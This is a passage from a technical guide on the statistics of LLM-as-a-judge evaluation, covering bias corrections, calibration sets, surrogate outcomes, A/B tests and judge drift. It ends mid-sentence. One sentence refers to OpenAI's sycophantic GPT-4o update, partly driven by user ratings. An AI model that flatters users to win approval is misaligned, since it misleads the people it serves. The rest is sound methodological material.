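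A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by giving the judge's verdicts a weight. The formula then becomes:

defect rate = defect rate on labelled items + weight × (flag rate on all items − flag rate on labelled items)

A weight of 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference, and a weight of 0 leaves out the judge's verdicts. The best weight for the shop is about 0.61, which lowers the margin to 5.5 points.

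Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that no standard method improves on this in large samples when each verdict and label is either yes or no. They also prove that the Rogan–Gladen estimator has larger variance than ordinary prediction-powered inference unless the judge is perfect. Both results assume that the labelled items are a random sample of the items being measured.

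Their most efficient method replaces each verdict with the share of items given that verdict that reviewers found defective. For the shop, a flagged description counts as 0.875 of a defect and a passed one as 0.25. This is the same arithmetic as scaling the flagged and passed groups back to their real sizes. The method also works for judges that give scores, since the team can fit a curve relating scores to the reviewers' labels.

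Chen and colleagues tested the methods on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two models' answers. They used between 414 and 494 votes for each of three pairs of models and treated a random 10% as the labelled set. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, had net detection rates between 0.14 and 0.46. With Rogan–Gladen, the 90% intervals for a model's win rate averaged 76 to 96 percentage points wide, which makes them almost useless. They averaged 35 to 44 points with ordinary prediction-powered inference and 27 to 30 with the efficient methods. By the usual formula, the 40 to 50 human votes alone would have given intervals about 24 to 26 points wide, so these judges appear to have added no precision.

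### When the labels are older than the traffic

Rogan–Gladen has an advantage when the labelled set no longer resembles the traffic, although it looks like the worst choice on the evidence so far. Suppose the shop improves its writing tool, the true defect rate drops to 10%, and the judge now flags 16% of new descriptions. The developers reuse the old labelled set, in which half the descriptions are defective.

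Fiedler shows that Rogan–Gladen has the same form as PPI++ with the weight set to 1 divided by the net detection rate. That weight is 1.67 here. The judge flagged 40% of the old labelled set and flags 16% of the new traffic, so each method's estimate is 50% minus its weight times the 24-point difference.

| Method | Weight | Margin before the change | Estimate after the change (truth: 10%) | What the method assumes has stayed constant |
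|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old labels alone | 0 | 6.9 points | 50% | The defect rate |
| PPI++ | 0.61 | 5.5 points | 35% | The share of defects among flagged and among passed items |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1 | 6.1 points | 26% | The judge's average error |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.67 | 9.1 points | 10% | Sensitivity and specificity |

Prediction-powered inference fails because the judge's average error depends on the mix of items. On the old set, the judge missed 30 defects and raised 10 false alarms, so its rate was 10 points too low. In the new traffic, it misses defects in 3% of all descriptions and wrongly flags 9%, so its rate is 6 points too high. The correction still adds 10 points, which raises the estimate from 16% to 26% when the true rate is 10%. The tuned version does even worse because it relies more on the old labels.

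Rogan–Gladen recovers the real change of 40 points by multiplying the measured change of 24 points by 1.67. Lee and colleagues ran a simulation that held the true rate at 50% and varied the labelled set's rate from 25% to 75%. Of the methods they compared, only Rogan–Gladen remained unbiased, which is their main reason for recommending it. Its assumption is reasonable when the same judge applies the same prompt to similar items whose defect rate has changed.

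The estimate is still imprecise, at 10% with a margin of 9 points. Lee and colleagues suggest choosing the numbers of defective and sound items in the calibration set to reduce this. Put in terms of defects, their approximate rule is:

labelled defective / labelled sound = (flagged / passed) × √(miss rate / false-alarm rate)

The miss rate is one minus the sensitivity. In the new traffic, the ratio of defective to sound descriptions is (0.16 / 0.84) × √(0.3 / 0.1), or 0.33, so the shop should use about 50 defective and 150 sound descriptions. That reduces the margin from 9.0 to 7.6 points. Sound descriptions matter more here because they make up most of the traffic, which magnifies any error in the false-alarm rate. Before the change, the rule gives 107 defective and 93 sound, close to an even split.

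To apply the rule, a team labels a small pilot set with at least ten items of each kind, estimates the two error rates, and then decides what else to collect. It can choose items by their reference labels, because sensitivity and specificity are each measured within one class. Choosing them by the judge's verdict without weighting would bring back verification bias.

The Rogan–Gladen correction fails when the judge's error rates change. The shop's improvements may have removed the blatant false claims and left the subtle ones. If its sensitivity has dropped to 0.5 as a result, the judge flags 14% of the new descriptions and the formula gives 6.7%. A change in the false-alarm rate distorts the estimate more. If instead the new tool writes more clearly and the judge wrongly flags 5% of sound descriptions rather than 10%, it flags 11.5% of all descriptions and the formula gives 2.5%. With a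 false-alarm rate of 3%, the estimate is −0.5%.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the length, style or type of a response may affect the judge's accuracy. They propose estimating error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses, correcting each group's result and then combining them. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) similarly stratifies a method that estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together. Both approaches need enough labels in every group, and neither helps with differences that the groups don't capture.

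New labels are better when the team has the resources to collect them. If reviewers labelled 200 randomly chosen descriptions from the new traffic, the labels alone would give a margin of about 4.2 points, and PPI++ would give about 3.6. Rogan–Gladen is mainly useful for the days between labelling rounds, when the judge has scored the new traffic but reviewers haven't labelled any of it.

### Comparing two versions

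Teams often compare two versions to see which is better, and they may calibrate the judge on one version and apply the correction to both. Fiedler tested this with questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice exam questions with known answers. Two judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. The table shows the results of applying each method to the verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large.

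| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, one shared calibration set | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, a separate set for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, a separate set for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw verdicts put the wrong model ahead, and the shared correction made the error larger, with an interval that still excluded zero. The judge's net detection rate was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's, so error rates from one model did not apply to the other. Separate Rogan–Gladen corrections for each model removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to use. The PPI++ estimate had the right sign, but its interval did not contain the true difference.

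Fiedler therefore recommends reporting each model's net detection rate and the difference between the two rates, with intervals. A clear difference rules out a shared calibration set, but sharing may be unsafe even when no clear difference is found. In mathematics, the true difference between the models was only 0.3 points, and the interval for the difference in the judge's net detection rate included zero. With Mistral Large as judge, the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, and the interval excluded zero. Separate PPI++ estimates for each model put the difference within about a point of zero.

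Correcting each condition's rates separately often gives a less striking result. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* did this for an automatic scorer in two conditions and put the difference between −14.6 and +19.7 points. The researchers concluded that the comparison could not support a headline claim. They also rejected prediction-powered inference with a separate audit set because it would have required the same unsupported assumption that the scorer's errors carry over.

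Results need correction even when the judge agrees closely with people. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports simulations of the risk of finding a difference that does not exist. On rating scales, this risk was highest when agreement between judge and people was between 0.80 and 0.90. For yes-or-no verdicts, higher kappa lowered the risk, but a judge with a kappa of 0.81 could still produce a false finding in about 37% of tests, instead of the intended 5%. A judge can agree with people on nearly every item and still be slightly biased towards one version. With enough items, a statistical test will detect that bias as a real difference between versions.

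Arawjo gives a constructed example in which the judge favors longer text. A tool writes feedback on practice job interviews, and its new version is instructed to write plainly, which makes the feedback shorter. The judge rates the two versions almost equally, 0.08 points apart on a 25-point scale. A person then rates 15 randomly chosen items from each version. Agreement between the judge and the person looks excellent, at 0.83, but prediction-powered inference estimates that the plain version is 1.43 points better, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. The true gain built into the data was 1.5 points.

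The correction can also do harm. Lee and colleagues used several judges to rank six models by win rate on Chatbot Arena. Over 100 random splits of the data, they counted how often the ranking exactly matched the one from human votes.

| Judge | Share of data used for calibration | Correct ranking from raw verdicts | Correct ranking after Rogan–Gladen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
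| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1's raw verdicts ranked the models in nearly the right order, and correcting them mostly added noise when there were few labels but helped when there were more. The same study supports Rogan–Gladen more clearly for single win rates. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the correction brought the average bias close to zero for all six models, and its 95% intervals, which were 18 to 27 points wide, contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of splits.

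### Testing a rate against a limit

Sometimes a team only needs to know whether the defect rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts the limit into a flag rate, then lowers it to allow for uncertainty about the judge. If the shop will release its writing tool only when fewer than 20% of descriptions are defective, the corresponding flag rate is 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.20, or 22%. With 100 defective and 100 sound labelled items, the method requires a flag rate below 17.7% to keep the risk of wrongly passing the tool to about 5%. The improved tool passes with a flag rate of 16%, provided the judge's error rates still apply.

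The gap between 22% and 17.7% arises mostly because the shop has to estimate those error rates. The tool's true defect rate must be about 13% for it to have an even chance of passing. If the shop knew the error rates exactly, 19% would be enough. Feng and colleagues found a similar gap for every practical method they tried. Their test beats one that uses just the human labels only when the judge is good enough, and versions of prediction-powered inference detected safe models more often than their test did. They accept this loss because their method shows which of the judge's error rates caused an inconclusive result.

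### When a judge saves labels

A correction needs human labels, so a team should check whether it would be more precise than an estimate from those labels alone. Lee and colleagues calculated when Rogan–Gladen meets this test, assuming unlimited verdicts and a large labelled set drawn from the same traffic. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed 85% for the correction to be more precise when half of the items are defective. The threshold rises to about 93% when 10% are defective and 99% when 1% are.

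None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker models. On AlpacaEval, another set of paired answers with human preferences, GPT-4.1-mini met it when estimating GPT-4's win rate. Whether a judge meets the condition therefore depends on the task as well as the model, and a shop's judge that checks claims against a data sheet may do better than one that has to predict people's tastes. The result applies only to Rogan–Gladen. PPI++ can give a poor judge less weight, so in large samples it does no worse than using the labels alone.

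*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half. The savings in the paper's experiments were even smaller. This limit applies to the shop's improved tool, because 90% of its descriptions are sound and the judge classifies 88% of them correctly. Better products are therefore harder to measure with few labels, unless the judge also improves or has evidence that the product lacked.

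Arawjo offers a practical rule based on the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels, written ρ². The labels then have an effective sample size of:

effective labels = labels / (1 − ρ² × (1 − labels / all items))

Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, which makes each human label about as informative as 1.5 labels used alone. Below 0.2, Arawjo recommends improving the judge or using the human labels alone. These thresholds apply to prediction-powered inference when the labeled items are chosen at random and exclude any used to tune the judge. Arawjo also advises at least 30 labels for each version under comparison, and the accompanying software, evalstats, does not report corrected results with fewer than 15.

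For yes-or-no verdicts, ρ² follows from quantities that the team already has:

ρ² = prevalence × (1 − prevalence) × (net detection rate)² / (flag rate × (1 − flag rate))

For the early writing tool, ρ² is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.36 / (0.4 × 0.6), or 0.375. The shop's 200 labels are then equivalent to about 316, and the judge falls just short of the recommended level. After the tool improves, the judge's error rates are the same, but ρ² drops to 0.24, and 200 new labels are equivalent to about 262.

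The support assistant's judge, with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 97%, does worse. When 1% of conversations are defective, its ρ² is 0.09, so 200 labels combined with its verdicts estimate the defect rate about as precisely as 220 labels alone. Those 200 labels would include only about two defects, too few for the usual margins of error to be reliable. The judge can still help reviewers find defective conversations, since 17% of those it flags are defective, but it adds little to their estimate of how many there are.

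## Testing whether better scores lead to better outcomes

A corrected defect rate estimates how often reviewers would find a defect, not whether the shop's customers are better off when the rate falls. If the reviewers' guideline differs from what customers care about, even a judge that matches the reviewers perfectly will have the same flaw.

Experts can agree with one another and still fail to predict how users will behave. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026), 15 experts tried to pick the winners of real A/B tests of web pages. They agreed with one another moderately well (kappa = 0.53), but their picks were no better than chance. An automated judge that reproduced their picks exactly would also have done no better than chance.

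A judge's score is a surrogate, meaning a measure that is cheaper or quicker to collect than the outcome it stands in for. The term comes from medicine, where a trial may track a marker in patients' blood instead of waiting years to see how long they live. Markers that correlate with survival across patients do not always predict which treatments extend it. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies this lesson to language models. A team that releases a new version because its score went up needs to know whether changes in the score predict changes in the outcome, which it cannot learn from the judge's agreement with human labels.

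### How a change can raise the score and harm the outcome

Suppose the shop's judge marks a support reply as complete if it covers every policy relevant to the customer's question. The outcome is whether the problem is resolved, defined here as the customer not contacting the shop about it again within two weeks. The developers then instruct the assistant to be more thorough.

| | Old version | New version |
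|---|---|---|
| Replies marked complete | 50% | 80% |
| Resolved when the reply was complete | 80% | 70% |
| Resolved when the reply was incomplete | 60% | 50% |
| Resolved overall | 70% | 66% |

In both versions, customers who get a complete reply are 20 percentage points more likely to have their problem resolved. Based on the old data, the developers would expect a 30-point increase in complete replies to raise the resolution rate from 70% to 76%. Instead, it falls to 66%. The new version lists every policy that might apply, and some customers miss the one sentence they need, which the judge does not measure.

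Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) attributes it to hidden factors that affect both the surrogate and the outcome. At the shop, question difficulty might be one such factor. Easy questions tend to get complete replies and to get resolved, so part of the 20-point gap may come from difficulty, which adding more policies to a reply doesn't change.

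*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the paradox. For the shop, higher scores must go with better outcomes, the new version must not lower the scores, and at any given score the new version's outcomes must be at least as good as the old version's. The shop's change meets the first two conditions but not the third, since complete replies now resolve 70% of problems instead of 80%. Checking the third condition requires outcome data from the new version, which the score was supposed to replace.

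### Comparing the change in score with the change in outcome

The evidence therefore has to come from past changes to the product, with each change counting as one observation. Schultzberg's term for the property a team needs is trial-level surrogacy: across many comparable changes, the effect on the score predicts the effect on the outcome. The paper proves that a score can have this property without being a good surrogate within each experiment, and the other way round. The check has four steps:

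1. Assign customers at random to the old or the new version, having chosen the outcome and the waiting time in advance.
2. Draw random conversations from both arms of the experiment, and have the same version of the judge score them without knowing which arm they came from.
3. Subtract the old version's average score from the new version's, do the same for the outcome, and record both differences with their standard errors.
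4. Repeat this for many changes, and examine how well the score differences predict the outcome differences.

The choice of outcome in the first step matters as much as the rest of the procedure. For example, OpenAI's A/B test of the sycophantic GPT-4o update relied partly on the same kind of ratings that had helped cause the problem.

The second step follows Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* (May 2026), which recommends running judges on the data from the A/B test itself. But measuring scores and outcomes on the same customers can make a judge look better than it is. If the new version happens to get more easy questions, its scores and its resolution rate will both rise. Schultzberg simulated this with a true R² of 0.60, where R² is the share of the variation in outcome effects that the score effects explain. The estimated R² was 0.86 when the errors in the two measurements had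 a correlation of 0.3, and 0.98 when the correlation was 0.5. A team can avoid most of this bias by scoring the conversations of some customers and measuring the outcome for others.

A judge whose error rates differ between the two arms can reverse the result, as Mistral Large did with the two models' biology answers. Even a small difference can be enough. Suppose the share of sound replies rises from 63% to 65%. The judge flags 95% of defective replies in both arms, but it passes 90% of sound replies in the old version's style and only 87% in the new one's. The measured share then falls by 0.25 points, although the true share rose by 2. Reviewers therefore have to label some conversations from each arm.

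### How many experiments are enough

Suppose the shop has run 20 experiments, and the version with the higher score also had the better outcome in 15 of them. That is 75% agreement, with a 95% confidence interval from about 51% to 91%, so the judge may be excellent or barely better than chance.

A coin flip may also be the wrong baseline. Dooskin studied a consultancy's library of A/B tests on web pages, in which the new variant had won 257 of the 337 tests with a recorded winner, so always picking the new variant would have been right 76% of the time. On 33 tests where every vote of Dooskin's judge agreed, the judge picked the recorded winner 76% of the time, while always picking the new variant would have been right 94% of the time. In live experimentation the imbalance is often reversed because most new ideas do not win, so always picking the old version might do well. The shop should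 therefore compare its 75% with the accuracy of always picking the new version or always picking the old one, whichever is higher.

Many recorded winners are also doubtful. When Dooskin recalculated the results, 44% of the winners came from tests without a statistically significant difference. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.14 with all the recorded winners and 0.11 with the significant ones, and the interval for the second figure included zero. If the doubtful labels were merely noisy, the judge should have agreed with them less than with the reliable ones, but it agreed with them slightly more. Dooskin suggests that the model and the people who compiled the library share the same beliefs about what should work. The difference is small enough to be chance, but another result is consistent with that explanation. Judges with different models or prompts had kappas of 0.74 to 0.88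 with one another but only about 0.2 with the outcomes, so a second judge's agreement adds little evidence about the outcome.

Dooskin's company, Squoosh, sells predictions of this kind, which makes the negative results more credible. But the judge was given only screenshots, and other judges have done better with other material. In *A/B Agent* (2026), DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored proposed product strategies on qualities such as correctness, strength of evidence and feasibility. Its overall scores correlated with the A/B test results at 0.67, and its correctness scores at 0.74.

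Counting agreements in direction also wastes information, because it treats a large improvement and a tiny one alike. Using the sizes of the differences is better, but random error in both measurements makes the relationship look weaker than it is:

observed R² = true R² × real share of the variance in score differences × real share of the variance in outcome differences

Schultzberg gives the example of a support assistant where the true R² is 0.6. The changes' real effects on the score have a standard deviation of 2 points, and each experiment measures them with a standard error of 1 point, so real effects account for 80% of the variance in the measured effects. The real effects on the resolution rate have a standard deviation of 0.3 points and the same standard error, so they account for only half of the variance. The observed R² is therefore 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.24. Even with a true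 R² of 0.6, the judge would agree with the measured outcome on direction only about two times in three. The team can estimate the true R² by subtracting the known error variances before calculating it, but the estimate is imprecise with few experiments.

Even a strong relationship between scores and outcomes can still leave most changes in need of an experiment. Schultzberg derives a rule that releases a change without an experiment only if the risk that it does not help users is at most 10%. For the same support assistant, the rule releases a change if the score rises by at least 2.94 points, abandons it if the score falls by at least 3.02 points, and sends everything in between to an A/B test. It releases 14% of changes and abandons 6%, which leaves 80% to test. These figures assume that the team knows the true relationship. When Schultzberg simulated rules with a 5% risk limit, one in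 five exceeded the limit if each rule was estimated from 100 past experiments, and 6% did with 400.

Schultzberg also tried the method on 183 real tests from the news site Upworthy, each comparing two headlines for the same article. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was the share of people who clicked. Both measurements were fairly precise, but the corrected R² was only 0.023. A headline would have needed a gain of 134 points on a 100-point scale to be released without a test. This is weak evidence against judges in general, since clarity differs from appeal and a different rubric might have worked. But a team could easily have validated this judge against editors' opinions of clarity without noticing that it did not predict clicks.

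Pooling experiments on different kinds of change gives a larger sample, but it can make the score look more or less predictive than it is. In one simulation, the R² was 0.72 for changes meant to resemble prompt edits and 0.02 for changes meant to resemble a switch to a new model. The pooled R² was 0.27, too low for the first kind and too high for the second. Schultzberg also constructs an example in which two groups each have an R² of zero but a combined R² of 0.81. This happens when one group has both higher scores and better outcomes on average, even though the score doesn't predict outcomes within either group.

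### When the judge decides what gets tested

Spotify describes its process as a funnel in which evaluators discard weak candidates and experiments then test whether the remaining ones help users. Only about 12% of its A/B tests result in Spotify releasing a change that had a positive result, so discarding weak candidates early avoids many experiments. The team learns something useful from about 64% of tests, including by catching harmful changes and ruling out ideas.

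Spotify's teams also roll back about 42% of launched experiments to protect secondary metrics, such as session length, crash rates and retention. According to the post, no evaluator had flagged those problems. This is a strong reason to keep the experiments, because a judge of relevance or tone cannot detect a crash. The post does not report how often the judges' preferences matched the experiments' results, so outsiders cannot tell how well the judges screen.

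Screening makes that question harder to answer, even for the company itself. If only variants that the judge liked reach an experiment, nobody finds out whether the rejected ones would have worked. Schultzberg shows that screening can also make the judge look better than it is once the team corrects for noise, even though a narrow range of scores usually weakens a correlation. The tested variants' scores may vary so little that the correction subtracts more variance than there is, and standard software then reports a perfect relationship. In the paper's example, a true R² of 0.6 comes out as 1. A team that knows the exact screening rule can adjust for it. The shop could also include a few randomly chosen rejects in an experiment, as long as they are not dangerous.

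A team that releases high-scoring changes without an experiment also lacks experimental evidence that those changes help users. Schultzberg simulated a product in which large gains in the score stopped helping users partway through. The release rule then approved about 19 of every 150 candidates, and 31% of those did not help users, above the promised limit of 10%. Monitoring the experiments that the team still ran on candidates with middling scores detected the problem in fewer than 2% of simulations, while running experiments on a random 40% of the changes that the rule would have released detected it in 96%.

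Nubank's support assistant is the best-documented case of a judge's scores correlating with experimental results. After checking the judges against analysts' labels, Gupta and colleagues tested ten versions of an agent that answers questions about the delivery of bank cards. They measured satisfaction with a survey after each conversation that asked how likely the customer was to recommend the service. Versions with lower judged failure rates generally had higher satisfaction. The two best versions cut the failure rate by 20 to 25 points and raised satisfaction by about 37 points, while a version that barely improved on the judges' measures had little effect on satisfaction. An assistant can also raise its satisfaction score by handing difficult customers to people, but here the share of customers who solved their problem without a human agent rose by 29 points.

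Gupta and colleagues conclude that better scores reliably predict better results in production, which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. They give no correlation coefficient, and with ten versions even a correlation of 0.8 would have a 95% interval from about 0.34 to 0.95. The versions are not independent, because later ones added tools and procedures to earlier ones and the team measured every version against the same baseline. The team had also already used the judges' scores to drop unpromising versions.

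Results from Nubank's other agents suggest that the relationship between judged failures and satisfaction varies by product. The debt-management agent's judged failures fell by only 3.5 points, but satisfaction rose by 40. For the credit-limit agent, failures to use the customer's account details fell by 15 points and failures of empathy by 11, but satisfaction rose by only 4.5. The agents had different judges and baselines, so the comparison is rough. Still, a team that had learned from one agent how much satisfaction rises with each point drop in failures would have made a very poor forecast for the other.

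### Netflix's synopsis judge

Sometimes a company has plenty of outcome data but no experiment that varies the score. Netflix uses language models to judge the short synopses that help members choose a show. sysdesign-wiki's *Evaluating Netflix Show Synopses with LLM-as-a-Judge* summarises an April 2026 post by the company's staff. The model judges agree with Netflix's creative writers at least 85% of the time on about 600 synopses. After eight rounds of calibration and a switch from a four-point scale to pass or fail, the writers still agreed with each other only about 80% of the time. Netflix then had a language model combine the writers' scores into one label, and writers reviewed the cases where the scores disagreed substantially.

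Netflix compared the scores with how often members who saw a synopsis started watching and how often they stopped soon afterwards. Most shows have several synopses, so it could compare synopses of the same show. This keeps differences in popularity between shows from accounting for the whole relationship. Members who saw higher-scoring synopses were more likely to start watching and less likely to stop soon afterwards. The precision and clarity scores were especially predictive.

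The link between scores and outcomes is correlational. In a passage quoted by sysdesign-wiki, Netflix says "we don't have clean, experimental variation in LLM scores". Netflix personalises what members see, so the members who get a show's clearest synopsis may differ from those who get another one, and they might have watched anyway. Randomly showing members a high-scoring or a low-scoring synopsis of the same show would test whether the synopsis made the difference. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-week experiment on Netflix's recommendation explanations, but it compared showing explanations with showing none.

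The evidence is still useful for Netflix's purpose of finding weak synopses weeks or months before a show's debut. Writers fix the synopses that fail, and a wrong flag takes some of their time. However, viewing and abandonment are themselves surrogates, which Netflix has validated in A/B tests as early signs of whether members keep their subscriptions. The judge is therefore two steps away from retention, the outcome Netflix ultimately cares about.

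### Causal Judge Evaluation

A team that cannot run hundreds of experiments can check the surrogate separately for each new system. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) proposes a method that starts with a small set of outputs from a base system, each with a judge's score and a costly label. The method fits a curve that converts scores into expected labels and never falls as the score rises. The curve can also correct for judges' preference for longer responses. The team then has the judge score many outputs from each new system and averages the converted scores.

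Before trusting that average, the team collects some costly labels for the new system, typically 50 to 200, and tests whether the curve still fits:

average error = average of (costly label − label predicted from the score)

If the average error is clearly different from zero, the method does not report an absolute value such as "72% resolved". The team then has to fit a new curve for that system or rely on the costly labels alone. The method may still report a ranking, but Landesberg and Narayan warn that an error specific to one system can also reverse a ranking.

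This test would have worked on the shop's thorough assistant. The old version's data predict a resolution rate of 76% for the new one, while the true rate is 66%, so the average error is −10 points. With outcomes from 200 conversations, the test would detect the error about 86% of the time. With 50, it would detect it only about a third of the time, so a pass on a small sample is weak evidence that the curve still holds. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in the average, for example if the curve's predictions are too high for long replies and too low for short ones.

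Landesberg and Narayan tried the method on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, with responses from five systems. Four were versions of Meta's Llama model, and the fifth gave deliberately unhelpful answers. GPT-4.1-nano was the cheap judge, and GPT-5's scores served as the expensive labels, so the experiment used no human ratings or data on user behaviour. It therefore shows that a cheap model's scores can predict an expensive model's scores, but it did not test whether either model's scores predict what users want.

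With costly labels for 5% of the prompts, the method ordered 99% of the pairs of systems correctly, for about a fourteenth of the cost of having GPT-5 score everything. That cost excludes the labels for the test, which would add an estimated 10–20% at first. Across all sample sizes and label budgets, the method improved ranking modestly, ordering 94% of pairs correctly compared with 91% for the raw scores. It improved the estimates of levels much more. Excluding the unhelpful system, the recommended intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while intervals calculated from the raw scores never did.

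The curve fitted three of the four new systems. For the unhelpful one, it predicted scores 0.31 too high on a scale from 0 to 1, and the method correctly reported no level. But a system designed to be bad is an easy case. The shop's thorough assistant, whose error was a third as large, is closer to what a product team would encounter. The failure was subtler in a separate test on programming tasks, where GPT-4o-mini overrated its own code by 0.065.

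Like prediction-powered inference, the method is inaccurate when the labelled set does not resemble the traffic. When Landesberg and Narayan changed the share of positive labels in the calibration set from about half to 30% or 70%, the method's estimates were off by about 14 points, while the Rogan–Gladen correction stayed nearly unbiased.

How much the method saves depends on what the costly label is. If it is an expert's opinion, a team can generate answers from a new system, pay for 200 labels and run the test before any customer sees the system. If it is a customer's behaviour, some customers have to use the new version first, so the shop would still need a small experiment for every change. The judge's scores could make the estimates from that experiment more precise.

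## Detecting whether the traffic, the product or the evaluator has changed

Every measurement of a judge describes the weeks when the team collected the data. Drift is any later change that makes the measurement misleading. It can occur in customers' requests, the product, the judge, or the standard that reviewers apply, and a dashboard of flag rates does not show which of them changed.

Suppose that 1% of the support assistant's conversations are defective. The shop's judge has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 97%, so it flags 3.6% of conversations. In January the flag rate rises to 5.0%. Three quite different events would each produce that figure:

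- Customers send different requests. The assistant mishandles 5.5% of conversations about returns and 0.5% of the others. After Christmas, returns grow from 10% to 60% of conversations, which raises the defect rate to 3.5%.
- The product gets worse. A new version of the assistant makes more mistakes on every kind of request, and the defect rate rises to 3.5%.
- The judge changes. The supplier updates the underlying model, and the judge's specificity falls from 97% to 95.6%. The defect rate is still 1%.

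If the shop changes its labelling guideline to count curt replies as defects, reviewers will find more defects in the next audit sample. The corrected defect rate will then rise, even though customers are getting the same replies as before. The judge's flag rate will stay the same until someone also edits its rubric.

| What changed | Measurement that reveals it | Sign of this change |
|---|---|---|
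| Requests | Share of conversations by topic, language and type of customer | The mix shifts, but the defect rate within each type does not |
| Product | Old and new versions answer the same requests, and people label the replies | One version's replies have more defects |
| Judge | The current judge re-scores a fixed set of human-labelled items | Its scores on those items change |
| Labelling standard | Current reviewers relabel old conversations without seeing the old labels | New and old labels differ more than two reviewers normally would |

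In January, the developers could start by comparing flag rates within each topic. If the judge still flags 6.1% of conversations about returns and 3.3% of the others, as it did in December, the new mix of requests explains the rise. Neither this check nor re-scoring fixed items needs new human labels, so the shop can do both every day. The other two measurements take reviewers' time, so the shop might save them for a new release, a revised guideline or an unexplained alarm.

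### How judge updates change scores

Updating the model behind an automated judge can change its scores substantially. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 language models graded 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The average score changed by more than chance would explain in all five pairs of older and newer models compared. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5 did. A school that switched from 4.5 to 4.6 between two rounds of essays would have seen scores fall sharply even if its pupils wrote just as well as before.

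Specifying an exact model version only delays this problem, because the provider can withdraw that version, as happened with one of the 12 models during the study. Correlation with human scores would not reveal the problem. All 12 models had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56, although the harshest and the most lenient differed by 219 points on average.

Re-scoring a few fixed items works better. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions would have detected four of the five changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points, would have taken about 100 essays. Sunkavalli found that calibrating each version on 100 human-scored essays removed the false 133-point decline on average, although a single calibration could still be off by about 13 points.

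*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) used 348 machine-learning research proposals to test whether newer judges are harsher, as many teams expect, and found no such rule. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations. Mistral Small 3.2 was also more lenient on average than version 3.1, but it had a worse problem that the average did not show. It gave 93% of proposals the same score, so its scores had mostly stopped distinguishing between them. It still wrote a specific justification for each proposal and listed more defects in the flawed ones.

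Zhang and Yang recommend three checks before a team adopts a new judge, which take about 200 calls on a set of human-labelled items. The team should not deploy the new judge if more than half of its scores are identical or if it barely separates good items from bad ones. If its ranking differs from the old judge's by more than two runs of the same judge would differ, the team should re-score its old items or keep the old judge. If only the average score has moved, the team can correct for that. The thresholds are a starting point, because the researchers chose them after seeing much of their data.

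A fixed set of items can also give a misleading estimate of how much an evaluator has shifted. Gemma 4 was 0.30 standard deviations harsher than Gemma 3 on the chosen items but only 0.11 harsher on a wider pool, where the difference could have been chance. It was harsher on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so the average shift depended on the mix of proposals. GPT-5.5 was harsher than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations on the chosen items and by 0.73 on the pool. The shop would need to run both versions on the same live conversations to find out how much an update will change the figures on its dashboard.

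The same precautions apply to an edited prompt. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) found that prompt wording and the choice of model could shift the results of text-labelling tasks by 12 to 85 percentage points. A newer judge may not be more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared four successive MiniMax models on four sets of human judgements and found no statistically clear gain from one release to the next.

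### Anchor sets

A supplier may change a judge without telling anyone, so the shop cannot wait for an announcement before re-scoring its fixed items. Li describes a way to do it continuously with an anchor set, a fixed set of human-labelled items that the judge scores again and again:

1. Before monitoring starts, the team sets aside some outputs with human labels. Li's main experiments used 200.
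2. After every fifth live output, a program picks one anchor at random and the current judge scores it again.
3. The program calculates the gap between the judge's score and the human label, both on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. It compares this gap with the baseline, which is the average gap when monitoring began.
5. It uses the difference to update a running bet that the judge has changed.

The product cannot affect the anchors, so a lasting change in the gap has to come from the judge. Li rescales the gap so that it also runs from 0 to 1:

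gap = (judge's score − human label + 1) / 2

The bet starts with a wealth of 1, and each re-scored anchor multiplies it:

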